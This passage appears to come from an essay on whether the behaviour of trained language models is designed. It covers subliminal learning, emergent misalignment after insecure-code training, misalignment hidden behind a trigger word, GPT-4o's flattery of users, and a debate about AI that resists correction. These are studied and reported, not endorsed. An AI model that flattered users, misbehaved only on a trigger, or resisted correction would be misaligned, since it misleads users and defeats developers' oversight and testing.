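Numbers from a model without the owl instruction, or from models with other favourite animals, had no such effect. Putting the owl model's numbers in the context instead of training on them also had no effect. Training on numbers passed on misalignment too. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it produce lists of numbers, and removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. A copy trained on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, gave misaligned answers about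 8 per cent of the time.

The effect generally required both models to have the same starting parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that these two share a starting point. If the numbers had contained hidden references to owls, other models should have been able to learn from them too.

The two-parameter network from the forgetting example, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, also shows why the starting point matters. Here both parameters start at 1, and the "trait" is a high output for the inputs (1, 2).

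1. The first model trains towards the trait, which moves its parameters to (1.1, 1.2). Its output for (1, 2) rises from 3 to 3.5.
2. It then produces data on an unrelated input, (1, 0), for which its output is 1.1.
3. The second model starts at (1, 1) and learns to give 1.1 for (1, 0), so its parameters become (1.1, 1). Its output for (1, 2) is now 3.1, although it never trained on that input.

A third model starts with parameters (1.3, 0.85), so its output for (1, 2) is also 3. Training on the same data moves the parameters to (1.1, 0.85) and lowers that output to 2.8, away from the trait.

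Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two networks start from the same parameters and one takes a small training step. If the second then takes a small step to imitate the first, on any data, it never moves in the opposite direction to the first and almost always moves partly in the same direction. The theorem doesn't establish how far the second network moves, and it covers only one small step, while real training takes many.

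Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew and then weakened as they enlarged the LoRA adapter (the low-rank method described earlier), and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the context. With Qwen's usual system prompt in both training and testing, the model named the wolf in up to 50 per cent of answers, against 9 per cent before training. Without that prompt in testing, the highest figure was 13 per cent.

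These results make it less likely that traits pass easily between models in ordinary training, but they don't explain everything Cloud and colleagues found. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the owl result depended on an adapter. Cloud and colleagues also saw a similar effect in a small image classifier. It learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating another network's outputs that were unrelated to digits, as long as the two networks started with the same weights.

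The owl preference is a by-product, because no answer about animals counted towards the loss. Training produced the parameter change behind the preference because that change made the numbers more probable.

### How far developers could correct the side effects

| Behaviour | Classification | What prevented or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (R1-Zero) | Planned | Not applicable |
| Long, self-checking reasoning (R1-Zero) | Selected; DeepSeek hoped for new strategies but specified none | Not applicable |
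| Mixed languages (R1-Zero) | Probably a by-product | A reward for using one language |
| Flattery (GPT-4o) | Selected, not planned | Return to an earlier version |
| Goblins (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5) | Selected in Nerdy answers; at first a by-product elsewhere | Removing the reward, filtering the data |
| Misaligned answers after insecure code | By-product | A legitimate reason in the requests; later training on harmless examples |
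| Preference for owls | By-product | A different starting model |

The insecure-code experiments give the best evidence that developers can control how training generalises. Changing only the requests prevented broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which broad misalignment appeared only if at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. They cite further evidence that later training on a smaller number of harmless examples reduced it considerably, even when those examples came from a different narrow field. Developers who know about the effect therefore have several ways to avoid it.

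In a Qwen model, the misaligned tendency became distinguishable after about 40 updates and grew steadily while the model was still getting better at the coding task, so stopping the training early isn't a fix. Ordinary tests can also miss the effect. Betley and colleagues trained some models to give misaligned answers only when a particular word appeared in the request. Misalignment was also generally more common when questions were formatted like the training data.

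How quickly the developer could correct a fault depended on whether it still had a model without it. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it had kept the earlier version. References to goblins had built up over several models and got into the training data, so OpenAI had no recent version without them to return to, and by the time it found the cause it was already training the next model.

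## Does a designed process make the behaviour designed?

OpenAI chose the rewards that led to GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's goblins, but it wanted neither. Whether it still designed these behaviours depends on what counts as design. Four common arguments offer quick answers to such questions, and writing out their premises makes them easier to test.

### Whether design passes down a causal chain

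1. People designed the training process.
2. The training process determines the parameters.
3. The parameters determine the model's behaviour.
4. Therefore, people designed the model's behaviour.

The second and third premises leave out some influences, such as the random seed and the context. Even with these added, the conclusion follows only if whoever designs a cause also designs everything that cause determines.

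A designed process can produce results that nobody designed. Engineers choose a lottery machine's drum, its balls and the jets of air that mix them. During a draw, the positions and speeds of the balls presumably determine which six come out, but the engineers didn't design that result. If they had, the draw would be rigged. The same is true of a pseudo-random number generator, which involves no chance once it has a seed. A programmer writes all the code and types in 7 as the seed without much thought. The code then determines every number from that seed, even though the programmer didn't design any of them.

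The engineers did, however, design the draw to produce six different numbers between 1 and 49, each equally likely. The same result can therefore be designed under a general description ("six different numbers") but not under a detailed one ("4, 11, 19, 23, 38 and 40").

Dog breeding is closer to training, because breeders aim at particular traits and often get them. Someone who mates only the best herders over many generations can reasonably claim to have designed a herding dog, even if they know nothing about genes. Dalmatian breeders wanted a white coat with dark spots. Many Dalmatians are also deaf in one or both ears, partly because of the genes that make the coat white. Breeding produced both the coat and the deafness, but the breeders designed only the coat.

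The coat differs from the deafness because people had the coat in mind and chose the matings to get it. If that is the right test of design, the argument shows only that people designed the behaviour they planned. DeepSeek would then have designed R1-Zero's correct answers, but not its habit of writing "wait".

An opinion piece in The Daily Signal defends the broader conclusion for a general audience, describing every stage of a chatbot's production as "covered with our fingerprints". This is a good reply to anyone who talks as if language models had made themselves, but fingerprints are evidence only that someone took part. A person who explained rainbows on Reddit years ago may have contributed to a model's training without designing anything about the model.

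Bender's (2026) argument that the systems sold as AI are separate and "all purpose-built" doesn't show that their behaviour is designed, because much of a system's behaviour may have nothing to do with what its makers wanted from it. "Purpose-built" is a fair description of a chess program or a program that predicts how proteins fold. It applies less clearly to translation, another of Bender's examples, since GPT-3 could translate although OpenAI had trained it to predict text.

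I suspect many defenders care more about responsibility than about design.

Their case for responsibility can be made without this argument. If a lottery machine throws a ball into the audience and injures someone, the company is responsible, even though nobody designed the machine to do that.

### Whether a computer can do only what people order

1. A computer carries out its instructions and does nothing else.
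2. A trained model is a fixed computation that runs on a computer.
3. Therefore, it can do only what people instructed it to do.

The best-known source for this view is Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned. She denied that it could originate anything and added, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later versions of the remark usually insert "only".

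Lovelace also worked out how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in mathematics, with 25 operation cards however far the calculation went. She knew the rule and why it gave the right answers, though she didn't know every number in advance. For her, that was enough to count as knowing how to order the calculation. She accepted that someone could invent formulas at random and get results nobody would otherwise have thought of, but she considered this little more than an amusement.

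Developers of language models usually don't know the method either. The blogger segyges points out that nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the network will write. *AI Is Not Software* draws a related distinction between the code that builds a model, which it counts as software, and the model itself, which it doesn't. The argument therefore uses "instruct" in two senses. The computer follows instructions at every step, as the first premise requires, but the conclusion requires that someone asked for the outcome.

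In one of his replies to Lovelace, Turing (1950) agreed with Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines she knew but didn't rule out one that learns. He added that Babbage's engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

Turing also considered the claim that machines can never surprise people. He wrote that they often surprised him, largely because he calculated too hastily, and he expected critics to reply that this showed only his own carelessness. More usefully, he explained why people make the mistake of believing the claim. They tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once, and so that whoever wrote a machine's rules must have known the results.

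Turing's description of a learning machine comes closest to a language model. Instead of programming an adult mind, he suggested programming something like a child's and teaching it. If it learned badly, the experimenter would change the design and try again. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Similarly, today's developers can forecast a model's average scores without knowing how it gets its answers.

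He also asked how a machine with fixed rules can learn. He answered that learning changes only less basic rules, which hold temporarily, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. Training a language model changes its parameters but not the update rule, which is permanent in this sense.

Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", such as typing a false statement. A model can give the wrong date for a battle without any error of functioning, so people who say that it "only follows its programming" are right about the individual steps. Someone could defend the stronger version of their argument by saying that real originality requires consciousness, but Turing regarded that as a different argument.

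### Whether makers can control what they have grown

1. Gradient descent finds the parameter values, and engineers don't choose them.
2. If engineers didn't choose a mechanism, they don't understand it.
3. If they don't understand a mechanism, they can't control what it does.
4. Therefore, the makers of a language model neither understand nor control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their summary that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". On the book's website, *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes the result of training as a mostly working answer that a simple optimiser stumbled on by trial and error. Some developers describe it similarly.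 In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's view that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore prefers to describe training as a search. She says engineers build a process that searches all possible parameter settings for the best "mind" and stops when every direction leads to something worse.

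The first premise is true, but these descriptions exaggerate. Training is more directed than what people usually mean by trial and error, because backpropagation calculates a direction before each step. A pretraining run passes through only a tiny fraction of the possible settings and usually ends on a schedule. The loss of any setting depends on the training text, so developers who change the corpus also change which settings have a low loss. The word "found" therefore wrongly suggests that the result existed whatever the developers did.

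The second premise is too strong. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that people know a great deal about how models are trained. But nobody has a thorough account of which abilities to expect models to develop without being trained for them, or can generally say how particular parameters produce a particular behaviour.

Trott illustrates the first gap with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its makers train it to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. He likes the metaphor of growing a model because gardeners also set conditions without controlling the details, but he says it doesn't explain what people fail to understand, or why. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, a 2025 paper, proposes a metaphor that gives human choices more room. A baker chooses a cake's flavour, though not where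 each bubble forms. The paper extends a comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to cover the whole life of a system, from finding the ingredients to tasting and selling the cake.

Researchers have also begun to fill the second gap. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on the book's website, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small Llama model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Much remains to be found. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small one may contain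 a billion or more concepts.

The third premise fails in more familiar cases, such as anaesthesia. Anaesthetists keep patients unconscious for hours, although scientists still disagree about how some of the drugs work. The reviewer at Understanding AI accepts the difference between growing and crafting, but points out that developers can change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it.

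Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution and conclude, "You don't get what you train for." In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

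But gradient descent's access to every parameter doesn't give developers the same access. Turing noted that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information they can pass on is roughly limited by the number of them. DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers with two yes-or-no verdicts each, which is at most about 1.3 megabytes of information. Pretraining text supplies far more, but developers select most of it in bulk and never read it.

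The two sides also mean different things by "what you train for", which could be what the reward favours or what the developers had in mind. When GPT-4o flattered its users, OpenAI got the first but not the second. The insecure-code experiments are better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because nothing in the training data rewarded praise for Nazis. But once researchers knew about the effect, they could prevent it by changing the requests in that data.

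Barnett and colleagues attribute the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to a cycle in which OpenAI released models, observed problems and corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this cycle fails with an AI that can resist correction, because the methods must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually, with many intermediate systems to learn from. Evidence from current models can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that developers can control much of a model's behaviour without understanding it, as long as they notice faults and can still fix them. Limited understanding still limits control, because a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a certain word may pass every test.

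### What can be new when the parameters are fixed

1. The parameters don't change in ordinary use.
2. Everything the model does comes from its parameters.
3. Therefore, nothing it does in use can be new.

The second premise leaves out the context, and the conclusion is unclear about what kind of novelty it rules out. If "new" refers to parameters, the argument is correct but uninformative, because the conclusion only repeats the first premise.

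A fixed system can easily produce new outputs. A multiplication circuit never changes after it is made, yet if it is given two random twenty-digit numbers, it will almost certainly compute a product that nobody has computed before. A language model can write a new sentence in the same sense, but the novelty is no evidence that the sentence is good.

New abilities are harder to classify. The transformers trained on linear functions already had the capacity to work out such functions, but they could predict a particular one only when the context included examples of it. The difference is like that between being able to learn Greek and already speaking it. A model with fixed weights keeps the same capacity to learn from its context, but what it can do at a given moment depends on the text, notes and tools available to it. An ability may also seem new only because nobody had tried the prompt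 that brings it out.

A response can be new even if the function from contexts to probabilities already settles it, just as a mathematical proof can be new although the theorem already follows from the axioms. A strict defender could reply that a prompt only reveals what was there, but Turing criticised this way of thinking because it leaves no value in working out the consequences of what one knows.

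The website for the book If Anyone Builds It argues that models can already surpass their training data, so they are not limited to repeating what people have said. R1-Zero may be an example, since it improved at mathematics without human example answers. But it improved while training was still changing its parameters, so its gains are not evidence about what a finished model can do.

### Intention, foresight and control

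A developer intends an effect if producing it is part of the plan, foresees it if they expect it to happen, and controls it if they can change it. One way to tell intention from foresight is to ask whether the plan would have failed without the effect. DeepSeek kept its reward for using a single language even though a test on a smaller model had shown slightly lower programming scores with it. DeepSeek would presumably have been pleased if the scores had not dropped, so it foresaw the drop without intending it.

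| Effect | Intended? | Foreseen? | Within the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower programming scores with the language reward (DeepSeek) | No | Yes, after the test | Yes, by dropping the reward |
| Flattery (GPT-4o) | No | Apparently not | Yes, by withdrawing the update |
| Creature words (GPT-5.5) | No | Apparently not when training began | Partly, with an instruction in Codex |

Developers can also intend an effect and fail to produce it. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to a corpus to weaken a model's knowledge of the subject, but its scores often rose.

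A model's output alone doesn't show whether its builders foresaw or controlled it. On 8 July 2025, Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* argues that it matters whether the builders deliberately instructed this or had trained a system that did it without being told to. They could also have asked for something else, such as bluntness, and got more than they wanted. If they instructed it, they had control and used it badly. In the other two cases, they lacked foresight and, at least for a while, control.

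### Keeping an unplanned behaviour

Suppose testers find that a new model points out errors in users' spreadsheets without being asked. The developer hadn't anticipated or planned this behaviour, but likes it and deliberately leaves it in when releasing the model.

The Scottish Fold cat is a real case of this kind from animal breeding. Susie, a farm cat found in Scotland in 1961, had folded ears because of a chance mutation. Nobody planned her ears, but breeders liked them and bred from her line to get more, so they did plan the ears of later Scottish Folds. The same mutation damages cartilage and can make the cats' joints painful. Breeders who know this and carry on foresee the damage but aren't breeding for it.

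By the same reasoning, the spreadsheet habit remains unplanned in the first model, because keeping it doesn't change how it arose. If the developer chose that checkpoint partly because of the habit, its presence in the released product is intentional. If the developer then writes the habit into its guidelines and successfully trains the next model towards it, the habit is planned in that model.

Whether a model's behaviour is designed depends on the developer's reasons. A team that picks the checkpoint with the best average score also keeps that checkpoint's other habits, including any that nobody has noticed, but it hasn't chosen those habits in any useful sense. If testers report a bad habit and the developer releases the model anyway because the rest is good, the habit is still unplanned, but the developer has knowingly accepted it.
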